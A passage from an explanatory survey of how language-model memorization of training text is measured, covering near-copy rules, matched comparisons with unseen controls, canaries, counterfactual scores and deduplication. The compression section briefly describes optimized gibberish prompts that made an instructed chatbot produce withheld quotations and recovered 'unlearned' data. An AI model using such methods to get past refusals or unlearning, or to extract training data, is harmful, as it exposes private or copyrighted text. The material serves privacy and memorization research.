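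That label is too generous for the whole 90%, because a competent model also gets many tokens right in text it has never seen, and a passage with a few misses may just be fairly predictable. The number of misses is more useful for showing how close the model came to reproducing a passage. Chen and Shokri recovered some of the suffixes with one or two misses by comparing the model's predictions with a reference model's, which suggests that at least some of these passages were close to extraction. The average number of misses also fell as the Pythia models grew, in line with other evidence that larger models memorize more.

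### What a ban on exact copies leaves behind

The case for counting near copies as memorization goes back to Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. They built a filter that checks, before the model adds each token, whether that token would complete a 10-token string on a list taken from the training data. If it would, the model has to choose another token. For The Pile, the list contained strings that occurred at least 10 times. They stored it in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a listed string but occasionally flags an unlisted one.

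The filter built by Ippolito and colleagues worked as designed, but the GPT-Neo models still reproduced training text. When the filter blocked a token, a model would often change a spelling, a space or a punctuation mark and then continue the memorized passage. An exact-match test would miss these passages, though a person would see them as copies. Ippolito and colleagues found similar near copies in the output of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which at the time had its own filter for long matches with public code.

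They also repeated the 2022 extraction test without a filter and with a looser match rule. They scored each output with BLEU, a machine translation measure that rates from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences two texts share, and counted every output above 0.75 as memorized. This found up to twice as many passages as exact matching. However, they chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warned that a human judge might not consider all of the extra passages copies.

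Edit distance is easier to interpret. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Google's 10% rule, for example, allows five edits in a 50-token suffix. A simpler version, Hamming distance, compares the texts position by position, so one extra word near the beginning can misalign everything after it. Another measure, the longest common subsequence, is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It allows gaps, so extra words don't break the series.

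### Adding up the near copies

Applying an edit limit to a single greedy output is easy. Finding the probability that random sampling will produce any near copy is much harder, because the tester has to add up the probabilities of every qualifying text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token suffix by no more than two substitutions. Sampling from the model and counting near copies avoids that sum, but a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

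Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a cheaper way, which costs about as much as 20 samples:

1. Give the model the true prefix and start building continuations, keeping at most 20 at a time.
2. Extend each continuation with each of its 40 most probable next tokens. This gives up to 800 candidates, whose exact probabilities under top-*k* sampling the method tracks.
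3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and repeat until they are one token short of the full 50.
4. Extend them once more, but keep all 800 results this time.
5. Pick out the results within five edits of the true suffix and add up their probabilities.

The sum is a lower bound because the search may have dropped some near copies. One variant of the search also discards any continuation that can no longer end up within the edit limit, which leaves more room for those that can.

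The search works because a suffix with a probability of at least 0.001 has to stay close to the model's top choices. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, so at most nine of the suffix's 50 tokens can differ from the top choice. The search covers exactly that region, but it could still return nothing for a passage whose probability is spread thinly over many variants.

An exact-match test can miss a passage that a model often reproduces with only small changes. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter model in Meta's first Llama series gave the true suffix a probability of 0.143. Its greedy output was a slightly different version with a probability of 0.148, so the standard greedy test counted the passage as not memorized. The model's total probability of producing the suffix with at most five edits was at least 0.716.

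Cooper and colleagues also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the predecessor of OLMo 3 32B. This is the clearest comparison of the two choices, because only the decoding and the match rule change:

| What the test counts | Identical suffix | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

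Allowing edits raised the rate more here than replacing the greedy output with a probability did, and the two changes together raised it by a factor of 4.2. Most of that increase seems to be real memorization, since the rates for Wikipedia text written after the model was trained stayed close to zero even with five edits allowed.

The effect can be even larger for a famous book. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* reached the threshold only when near copies counted. For about 80% of them, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens fell outside the model's top 40. The near copies often differed from the exact text by as little as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included several editions, in which case a test that requires an exact match with one edition would miss text memorized from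 another.

The gain from counting near copies varies by model and text. Larger Llama 2 models shift some of their probability for *Gatsby* from the exact text to near copies, while larger OLMo 2 models put slightly more on the exact Wikipedia text. A fixed correction factor therefore can't convert older exact-match rates into near-verbatim ones.

### Matching by meaning

The loosest rule in use does not require the wording to match at all. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied the examples that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant, mainly those for OLMo 2 13B, which its developers have published. They compared texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

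In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths question and its explanation but changed most of the answer options. The output's edit similarity to the training example was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, but its embedding similarity was 0.99. Across many outputs, Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by wording undercounts the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

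This factor is less certain than the gains from allowing a few edits. Barbero and colleagues set the embedding threshold at 0.95 after looking at examples. In a smaller test, the model's outputs had an average similarity of 0.89 with their closest training example, so the threshold isn't far above the average. Training sets for assistants also contain many variants of the same exercise, so a model that has learned the type of exercise can write a new one that closely resembles an example in the set. Measuring how often that happened would require a matched comparison.

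The rule does suit Barbero and colleagues' question of whether a competitor could recover the value of a developer's data. For that purpose, it matters little whether the answer options are the same. The researchers trained a model on about 930,000 examples generated by OLMo 2 13B, and it performed about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original examples, but was clearly worse at following instructions.

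### One sentence under four rules

The Wexcombe suffix has 16 words: "eleven minutes slow since the flood, and the council has twice voted to leave it alone." The table scores three possible outputs against it, counting words instead of tokens and ignoring punctuation. The edit rule allows changes of up to 10%, and the subsequence rule requires 90% of the words to appear in the right order. The last column is a guess at the result of an embedding test, based on the maths question above.

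| Output | Identical | Edit distance | Longest common subsequence | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ten minutes slow since the flood, and the council has twice voted to leave it alone" | No | 1 edit (6%): match | 15 of 16 words: match | Probably a match |
| "eleven minutes slow since the flood, and the council has voted twice to leave it alone" | No | 2 edits (12.5%): no match | 15 of 16 words: match | Match |
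| "eleven minutes behind since the flood, and councillors have voted two times to let it be" | No | 8 edits (50%): no match | 9 of 16 words: no match | Match |

Exact matching flags none of the outputs, though the first two are plainly copies. The 10% edit rule accepts the first, which gives the wrong clock time, and rejects the second, which only swaps two words. The wrong number hardly matters in a copied news story, but an output with one wrong digit in a phone number hasn't revealed the phone number.

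Looser rules find more memorized text but also let in more coincidental matches. How many more depends on the rule. Allowing five edits in 50 tokens added many passages in the OLMo 2 test and almost no false ones, because a near copy of that length is still very unlikely to arise by chance. Extra tries were nearly as safe in the Enron test, where almost no unseen emails counted as memorized until the number of tries passed 50,000, even when the rule required only a 10% chance of success. Short matches and matches by meaning are more likely to be coincidental. For example, a model could write the third output in the table after reading only another newspaper's report of the same vote.

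## Comparing training text with text the model never saw

A model can repeat text from its prompt whether or not it has memorized that text, as ChatGPT did with the *Star Trek* monologue and its parody. Cooper and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B, the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told it to repeat them word for word. It repeated 70.1% of these openings, and 70.6% of 3,000 openings from entries newer than its training data. It can't have memorized the newer entries, so the 70.1% can't be treated as an extraction rate.

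No serious extraction test would use that prompt, but predictable text can cause the same error less visibly. The 2020 study of GPT-2 used only short prompts, which ruled out "repeat after me" requests, but it still produced many false positives, such as outputs that counted upwards or repeated a phrase. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* deals with all of these cases by requiring a training passage to be more probable than comparable unseen text. Cooper and colleagues call this test a matched comparison because the tester runs the same procedure on both kinds of text.

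The earlier comparison tested GPT-Neo and GPT-2 XL on the same text. A matched comparison instead tests one model on text it was trained on and text it never saw, so it doesn't need a second model of similar ability.

### Setting the threshold

The tester first fixes the model, the decoding method, the way of choosing prompts and the score, which is usually the generation probability. The unseen passages, called controls, should resemble the passages under test in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable they are. For each passage under test, the tester then computes

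*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the number of controls. This is a conformal *p*-value. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so it requires no assumption about how they are distributed. The tester declares a passage memorized if *p* is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

Suppose that the Wexcombe sentence came from a local newspaper, and the tester has 99 sentences that the paper published after the model's training data ended. The five most probable of these controls have generation probabilities of 0.02, 0.004, 0.001, 0.0006 and 0.0002. The tester compares them with three older sentences:

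| Older sentence | Generation probability | Controls at least as high | *p* | Memorized at a 5% false-positive rate? | At 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wexcombe clock | 0.45 | 0 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence | 0.0008 | 3 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| Third sentence | 0.0002 | 5 | 0.06 | No | No |

At the 5% rate, a sentence has to score higher than the fifth-highest control. The third sentence only ties with that control, and ties count against a claim of memorization. At 1%, a sentence has to score higher than every control. This is the strictest rate possible with 99 controls, since *p* can't fall below 1/100.

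If an older sentence was not in the training data, it is one more unseen sentence from the same newspaper. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five.

That guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 controls the tester might have drawn, each of which would give a different threshold. If the tester draws the controls independently, 95% of possible sets will give a threshold with a true false-positive rate between about 1.7% and 10%. More controls narrow this range, which runs from 0.03% to 0.2% with 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%. The guarantee also applies to one passage at a time, so a tester who checked 1,000 unseen sentences at the 5% rate would wrongly declare about 50 of them memorized. It doesn't limit how often the test misses memorized text.

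The test also depends on controls that are well matched to the passages under test and absent from the training data. If the controls are harder to predict than those passages, the threshold will be too low and the test will produce false positives more often than its stated rate. If some controls were in the training data, they can push the threshold too high, and the test will miss memorized passages.

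### Old and new Wikipedia entries

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. Every passage had a 50-token prefix, and they tried suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens.

| Measure | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
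|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor set by the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Generation probability needed for a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, 7.54% of training passages matched. The false-positive rate, measured on control passages, was about a quarter of that. A study that tested only training text would have attributed all the matches to memorization. With 50-token suffixes, only one control passage matched, and it turned out to contain older text.

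The last two rows use generation probabilities instead of greedy outputs, which lets the tester choose the false-positive rate. Many unseen 10-token suffixes are so predictable that a training suffix stands out only if the model gives it a probability close to 1. A 50-token suffix stands out at a probability of about nine in a million. The short suffixes therefore had ten times the raw completion rate but gave less than half as much evidence of memorization. For this model and this kind of text, the 50-token threshold is more than a hundred times lower than the threshold of one in 1,000 that other studies have used, so those studies probably missed some memorized text.

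Because each model gets its own threshold, the method can also separate memorization from better prediction when comparing model sizes. With thresholds set at a 1% false-positive rate, and that 1% subtracted from the results, the method flagged 7.6% of the training passages for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 9.1% for the 13-billion model and 11.4% for the 32-billion model. Larger models seem to memorize more, at least in this family.

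### Memorized but out of reach

A single book isn't a random sample, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to it. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each of four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a newer book by the same author. They removed passages in the newer book that repeated older text, such as the many quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then scored overlapping 50-token suffixes throughout both books and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer one, rounded up to the next power of ten.

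| Training book | Newer control book | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage with a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Effectively none | Not reported |

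The thresholds are stricter than they look, since a probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens works out to an average of about 38% per token. No 50-token stretch of the new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* reached that average, while suffixes covering two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* did.

The 68.5% figure is imprecise, partly because its threshold is the highest score in one control book. Another control book could have given a different threshold, and no false-positive rate is given for this one. Cooper and colleagues also left quotations in the training books, and these quotations can add to the coverage. But more than half of the novel still counts as memorized under the much stricter threshold, so it seems safe to conclude that Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of it.

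Very few of the suffixes behind the weaker evidence could realistically appear in an output. Reproducing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of success. At a thousand tries per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it passes the matched comparison and is also nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* mentioned earlier meets both conditions. Allowing up to five edits per suffix raises the share to 18.7%.

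Random sampling can miss passages that other methods extract, though. The beam search described earlier, which takes little compute, recovered 10.4% of the novel verbatim, including 1.8% that 100,000 random tries would probably have missed. Researchers who report how much text is extractable therefore need to state their method as well as how much compute they used.

Morris and colleagues found an even wider gap between memorization and extraction in some of the models they trained themselves. A test based only on the probability the model assigned to each passage could tell training passages from unseen ones with a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. Greedy extraction recovered none of the training passages from the same models.

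### Passages that survive removal

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls it uncontroversial in machine learning that extracting a training passage is evidence of memorization. Two other papers from that year raise doubts about this.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when the passages a model can complete are no longer in its training data:

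1. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the documents for which it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 documents.
3. They deleted those 50-token passages from the training data wherever they occurred.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

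The new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted passages word for word, even though those passages no longer counted as training text under the usual definition.

The result depends heavily on what counts as deleting a passage. The 40% figure comes from removing only exact copies of all 50 tokens. The strictest filter removed any stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a deleted passage, which cut the share to about 1%. Much of what remained was simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication with a small OLMo 2 model, in which many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text tends to exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting one leaves the others.

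Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this deliberately. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing tokens at different places in every copy. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After training on copies of one text with half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed the original verbatim. Skipping some tokens of each passage during training, as in *Apertus*, may therefore not prevent memorization. A model can still piece the text together if the data contains several near copies with gaps in different places.

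Morris and colleagues have a different kind of evidence for their view that outputs don't prove memorization. They removed every duplicate 64-token sequence from web text, trained models on it, and compared extraction from the training set with extraction from 10,000 unseen passages. When the training set was very small, prompting with a 32-token prefix recovered every training passage. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for unseen text. They concluded that general predictability explains all successful extraction when the deduplicated dataset is large enough.

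### What near-duplicates explain

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates of training text from the passages it treated as unseen. A model trained on fifty slightly different versions of a famous speech has seen the speech, so completing a version missing from the training data is still evidence of memorization.

This is only partly fair to Liu and colleagues. Their strictest filter removed many near-duplicates, and the drop from 40% to 1% is the best available evidence that near-duplicates were responsible. They also searched the original training data for a random sample of the remaining cases and found near-duplicates of every one. They report no case in which a model composed a deleted passage from general knowledge alone. The two groups therefore mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether to call the deleted passages training text. For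 measuring memorization, counting near copies as training text makes more sense, because a model can still learn a sentence from a copy with a different comma.

Morris and colleagues also made a matched comparison, so their result doesn't count against the method. They found no excess over unseen text, so it wouldn't support a claim of memorization under Cooper and colleagues' rule. But their training data had no exact duplicates, and the Wikipedia experiment found a clear excess in a model trained on a real corpus. Extraction can therefore be entirely due to predictability in one dataset and mostly due to memorization in another.

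Part of the objection still holds. Completing a passage shows that the model has seen its content, but not which document the content came from. A model that completes a paragraph of a news story may have learned it from another site that copied the story. Conversely, if a developer searches the training data for exact copies of a text and finds none, the model may still have learned from it.

Counting near-duplicates doesn't completely settle what was in the training data either, because the rule needs a limit on how much a copy can differ. If the limit is five edits in 50 tokens, the copies with half their tokens replaced far exceed it. The original would count as unseen text even though the copies together contain all of it. This case is artificial, but excerpts and bad transcriptions could have a similar effect.

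### Compression as a test

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose looking for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a given text under greedy decoding. The prompt can be anything, including gibberish, and need not be the true prefix. They call the length of the text divided by the length of that prompt the adversarial compression ratio. If the ratio is above 1, the prompt is shorter than the text, so they infer that the missing information must come from the model's parameters. In one of their examples, a 4-token prompt produces the 12 tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question", for a ratio of 3.

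They search for such prompts by starting with five random tokens and letting an optimizer change them. If it succeeds, they try again with one fewer token; if it fails, they add five. The search can miss shorter prompts, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

The method is good at finding text that a chatbot has memorized but has learned or been told to withhold. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a Llama 2 chatbot not to give famous quotations. It refused an ordinary request for one, but a few optimized tokens made it produce the quotation. They also trained a small model to forget some invented author profiles. After 16 steps of this training, it could no longer answer any of the questions about them exactly, but short prompts still made it produce many of the answers.

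They also ran controls on Pythia models, using random strings of tokens and sentences from news articles published after training. They never found a prompt shorter than the target for either kind of text. But neither kind resembles a famous quotation, and they ran no controls on the Llama 2 and Phi models used in their forgetting experiments.

Cooper and colleagues tested a more closely matched pair of quotations on Llama 2 13B. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" passed, with a 14-token prompt for 17 tokens of text (a ratio of 1.21). A remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained, also passed, with a 22-token prompt for 23 tokens of text (a ratio of 1.05).

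Two problems weaken the Brunson example. First, Cooper and colleagues had to relax the success rule, because prompts that the original software marked as successful often failed to produce the text. They accepted an average probability of 90% per token, so the chance of producing the whole Brunson quotation in one try could be as low as about 9%. Second, the prompt contained several of the quotation's own words, and a penalty for such overlap might have brought the ratio below 1.

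One narrow pass under a looser rule shows why a fixed threshold of 1 needs checking, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often the method goes wrong. A ratio of 3 might still be strong evidence if new quotations of similar length and style never came close to it. The conformal test could use the compression ratio as its score and set the threshold from such quotations.

### When good controls are hard to find

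The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of any large model, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls. A tester can use recent detective stories by other writers instead, but those may be easier or harder to predict even for a model that has seen neither set. The test can then show only that the model predicts the Holmes stories better than modern detective fiction, which is a weaker result than predicting them better than unseen Doyle.

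A recently published passage can still contain older text. Cooper and colleagues eventually found older text in 12 of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls from 2024. The threshold was set at the highest-scoring control, so removing those 12 lowered it and raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. But a tester who removes too many high-scoring controls will set the threshold too low. For the book comparisons, a person checked the earlier source of each passage before removing that passage.

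New text may also describe events the model has never read about. Other pages in the training data may cover the events in an entry from 2022 but not those in an entry from 2024. The model could then complete the 2022 entry more accurately partly because it knows the facts, even if it hasn't memorized the passage. This probably matters little for 50 tokens of exact wording, but it matters more for a 10-token suffix that is mostly a name and a date.

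## Training models on purpose: repetition and deduplication

Researchers who train the model themselves can find good controls much more easily. They can randomly assign passages to be included in the training data or left out, so that the two groups differ only by chance. They can also decide how often each passage occurs, which lets them separate the effect of repetition from the effect of predictability. Public models reproduce passages that occur hundreds of times in the training data more often than rare ones, but the repeated passages are also more likely to be licences and other boilerplate, which are easier to predict anyway.

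### Planted random strings

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted invented secrets in training data and called them canaries. A canary has some fixed words and a random part, as in "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow a billion versions, and the researchers picked one at random to plant. After training, they ranked all the versions by the probability that the model gave them. Exposure turns the planted version's rank into a score:

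exposure = log₂(number of possible versions) − log₂(rank)

In this example the planted number ranked first, which gives the maximum exposure of about 30. A rank of 1,000 would give about 20, and a rank in the middle of the list would give 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses needed to find the secret by trying the versions from most to least probable.

Exposure is a matched comparison expressed on a logarithmic scale. The versions that nobody planted serve as controls, and the rank divided by the number of versions is the conformal *p*-value from the previous section, so exposure equals −log₂ *p*. The controls are very closely matched because the planted version was chosen at random. But exposures from tests with different numbers of versions aren't comparable, because the maximum depends on that number. With a thousand versions, it is only about 10. *Unmasking the Secret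 Code* (2026) repeats this warning and describes tests with codes planted in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Exposure is useful in these tests because it can detect slight memorization even when the model never outputs the code.

Greedy decoding can fail to produce a canary even when that canary ranks first. In the example, the model gave "0" the highest probability as the first digit, although the planted number began with "2".

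That model had only about 600,000 parameters and was trained on five megabytes of financial news. In a similar test, the researchers planted one sentence containing a social security number, and the model completed the number when given its first few digits. Training for too long didn't cause the memorization. In one run, exposure peaked at about the same time as the model's performance on new text.

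The largest test involved Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries between one and 10,000 times among more than a billion training sequences. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only 10, which means that about one in 1,000 possible versions of the canary ranked as high. They describe the canary as 1,000 times more likely than another random phrase, but exposure is based on ranks and doesn't measure how much more likely a phrase is. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary after four insertions. The researchers attribute the low Smart Compose values to the size of its training set. Most of their other models also made many passes through their data, so they trained on each canary more times than it was inserted.

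Canaries are useful for comparing training methods. Two models in the same study predicted text about equally well, but one memorized its canary far more strongly than the other. Canaries don't measure what share of a real training set a model has memorized, because few real passages look like random digits.

### Training with and without a passage

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the same idea to ordinary text. They trained many models on random subsets of a dataset and compared those that had seen a passage *x* with those that hadn't:

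mem(*x*) = average of *M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) when *S* contains *x* − average of *M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) when it does not

Here *S* is a random subset of the data, *A*(*S*) is a model trained on it, and *M* is the share of the passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. The averages are taken over many subsets and training runs.

Suppose that researchers calculate the score for three invented documents:

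| Document | Accuracy of models trained with it | Accuracy of models trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article about the Wexcombe clock, which occurs once | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| One of 200 copies of a software licence | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| A garbled table | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Counterfactual memorization measures the effect of training on one particular document. The licence scores almost zero because a model trained without one copy is still trained on many of the others. An extraction test would give the opposite result, since it measures what a model can reproduce regardless of the source, and every one of these models could probably reproduce the licence.

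Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets of about two million documents. Each model had 112 million parameters and trained on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not. In the news dataset, an old report printed in capital letters scored 0.65 and a story about a suspended student scored 0.28. Articles about stock options, which a website had generated from a template, scored less than 0.04. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with at least one near-duplicate, scores tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39).

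Training on random subsets takes far fewer models than removing one document at a time, which would require a separate pair of models for every document. Random differences between the two training runs in a pair would also hide the effect of a single document. Even with random subsets, rankings from separate groups of models began to agree closely at about 96 models per group, and 96 full training runs would be far too expensive for a large commercial model.

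The scores also describe a training procedure rather than any single trained model. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes over the data, although the models began to overfit after about five. The scores are therefore better for comparing documents than for estimating how much a large model memorizes when it is trained on most text only once or a few times.

An approximation that takes less computing replaces the second average with a single model trained on different data, much as the GPT-Neo study used GPT-2 XL. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes another measure that also takes less computing.

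### Training after removing repeats

Deduplication changes the training data on a larger scale. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, tried two methods on C4, a large collection of web pages:

- Exact-substring removal looks for any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one place and deletes the extra copies. It finds them with a suffix array, the kind of sorted index that Nasr and colleagues later used to check model outputs.
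- Near-duplicate removal compares whole documents. A technique called MinHash estimates how many five-token sequences two documents share, and the method then drops documents whose edit similarity to another is above 0.8.

Exact matching found that 7.18% of the tokens in C4 belonged to repeated strings. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times. The near-duplicate method flagged 3.04% of the documents.

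Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token string from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.926% for the model trained on the original, 0.189% with near-duplicates removed and 0.138% with exact duplicates removed. The models trained on cleaned data predicted new text at least as well as the one trained on the original.

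Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, retested the original model and the exact-removal model. In a million samples from each, they found 1,427,212 distinct 400-character training strings for the original model and 68,090 for the exact-removal model. That is a 21-fold drop, while Lee and colleagues' figures show a drop of about 14-fold after one training pass and nine-fold after two. The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because they used the same models. The factors differ partly because Lee and colleagues counted tokens, while Kandpal and colleagues counted each distinct string once, however often it came out.

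Kandpal and colleagues also found that, on average, models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the researchers studied text that was already repeated instead of choosing at random what to repeat. But it helps explain why early extraction attacks mostly recovered repeated text.

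### How many copies, in how much text, and when

The best evidence about repetition comes from *Hubble* (2025), in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same web text but inserted extra passages into the data for only one model in each pair. The passages came from books, Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each passage to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, or a number of times from a shorter list for the smaller collections. They also deleted web documents that already contained the passages, so that the counts would be right. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

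This design avoids the hundreds of training runs needed to measure counterfactual memorization. The passages in the training data, and the number of times each appeared, were chosen at random, so training one model amounts to running thousands of small experiments. To check that the insertions didn't affect one another, Wei and colleagues trained further models, each with only one kind of inserted passage, and got matching results.

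The table gives results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Each figure is the chance that the model gives a higher average token probability to a randomly chosen inserted passage than to a similar one left out of the training data. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
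| Passages from less popular books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This test could detect almost no trace of a single copy, but it could hardly miss the trace left by 64. How many copies it takes for memorization to appear also depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, average probability showed a significant effect at four copies, while word-for-word continuation showed none until 16.

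The size of the training set also mattered. When the same insertions were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every test. A copy count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the training set. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data, but this works only if the added data doesn't contain more copies of that text. A developer who collects five times as many web pages may also collect five times as many copies of a famous speech.

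Timing had a larger effect. By the end of training, models with 1 billion parameters showed no measurable memorization of passages inserted only during the first quarter. They memorized passages more when the copies were inserted only during the last quarter than when the same number were spread over the whole run. In the earlier, small-scale canary experiments, exposure similarly jumped each time the model trained on the canary, then fell as it trained on other text. Wei and colleagues didn't repeat the timing experiment with their larger models, which memorize more from fewer copies and may also forget less.

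The training method can change how repetition affects memorization. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts that occurred between 1 and 128 times. One model learned only to continue text from left to right, while the other learned much of its text by filling in a missing middle section, with each repeated excerpt cut at different points. They then gave both models 100 tokens of true prefix and counted a 32-token suffix as extractable if the model had at least a 0.001 probability of generating it.

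By that test, 3,279 suffixes (about 1.0% of those tested) were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 (about 0.7%) from the other. As the number of copies increased, the ordinary model's rate rose quickly at first and then more slowly, while the other model's rate rose roughly in a straight line and was higher at 128 copies. With longer suffixes, the other model's rate overtook the ordinary model's at a higher number of copies.

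These curves look very different from the thousand-fold increase from ten copies that Kandpal and colleagues found, but the two studies used different measures. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often text appears in unprompted output, whereas von Arx and Dieudonné counted how many passages pass a fixed threshold when the model is given their true prefix. A passage can become a thousand times more probable without crossing that threshold, and any increase after it crosses doesn't change the count. So even for a single model, no one figure describes how much ten copies increase memorization.

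### What deduplication misses

Exact-substring removal misses text that differs every few words. Lee and colleagues found pages in C4 that advertised flights in sentences that were identical except for the airports, countries and dates. Near-duplicate removal can catch such pages, but it compares whole documents, so it may keep two long articles that quote the same paragraph but otherwise have little in common. Exact-substring removal will catch the quotation only if at least 50 consecutive tokens match.

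In 2022, Carlini and colleagues also tested Lee and colleagues' three models, to see whether those trained on deduplicated data would still memorize text that was common in the original C4. They confirmed that deduplication reduced memorization overall, but argued that any method fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes will miss some repeats. There are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate, and removing everything that fits one leaves text that fits another.

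Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much altered copies contribute to memorization. They wrote 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens each, planted ten versions of each sequence in a public-domain book, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They left one version of each sequence unchanged and replaced a set number of tokens in the other nine. They tested how well the model's predictions separated the planted originals from similar sequences it had never seen, again on a scale where guessing gives 0.50.

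| Versions in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
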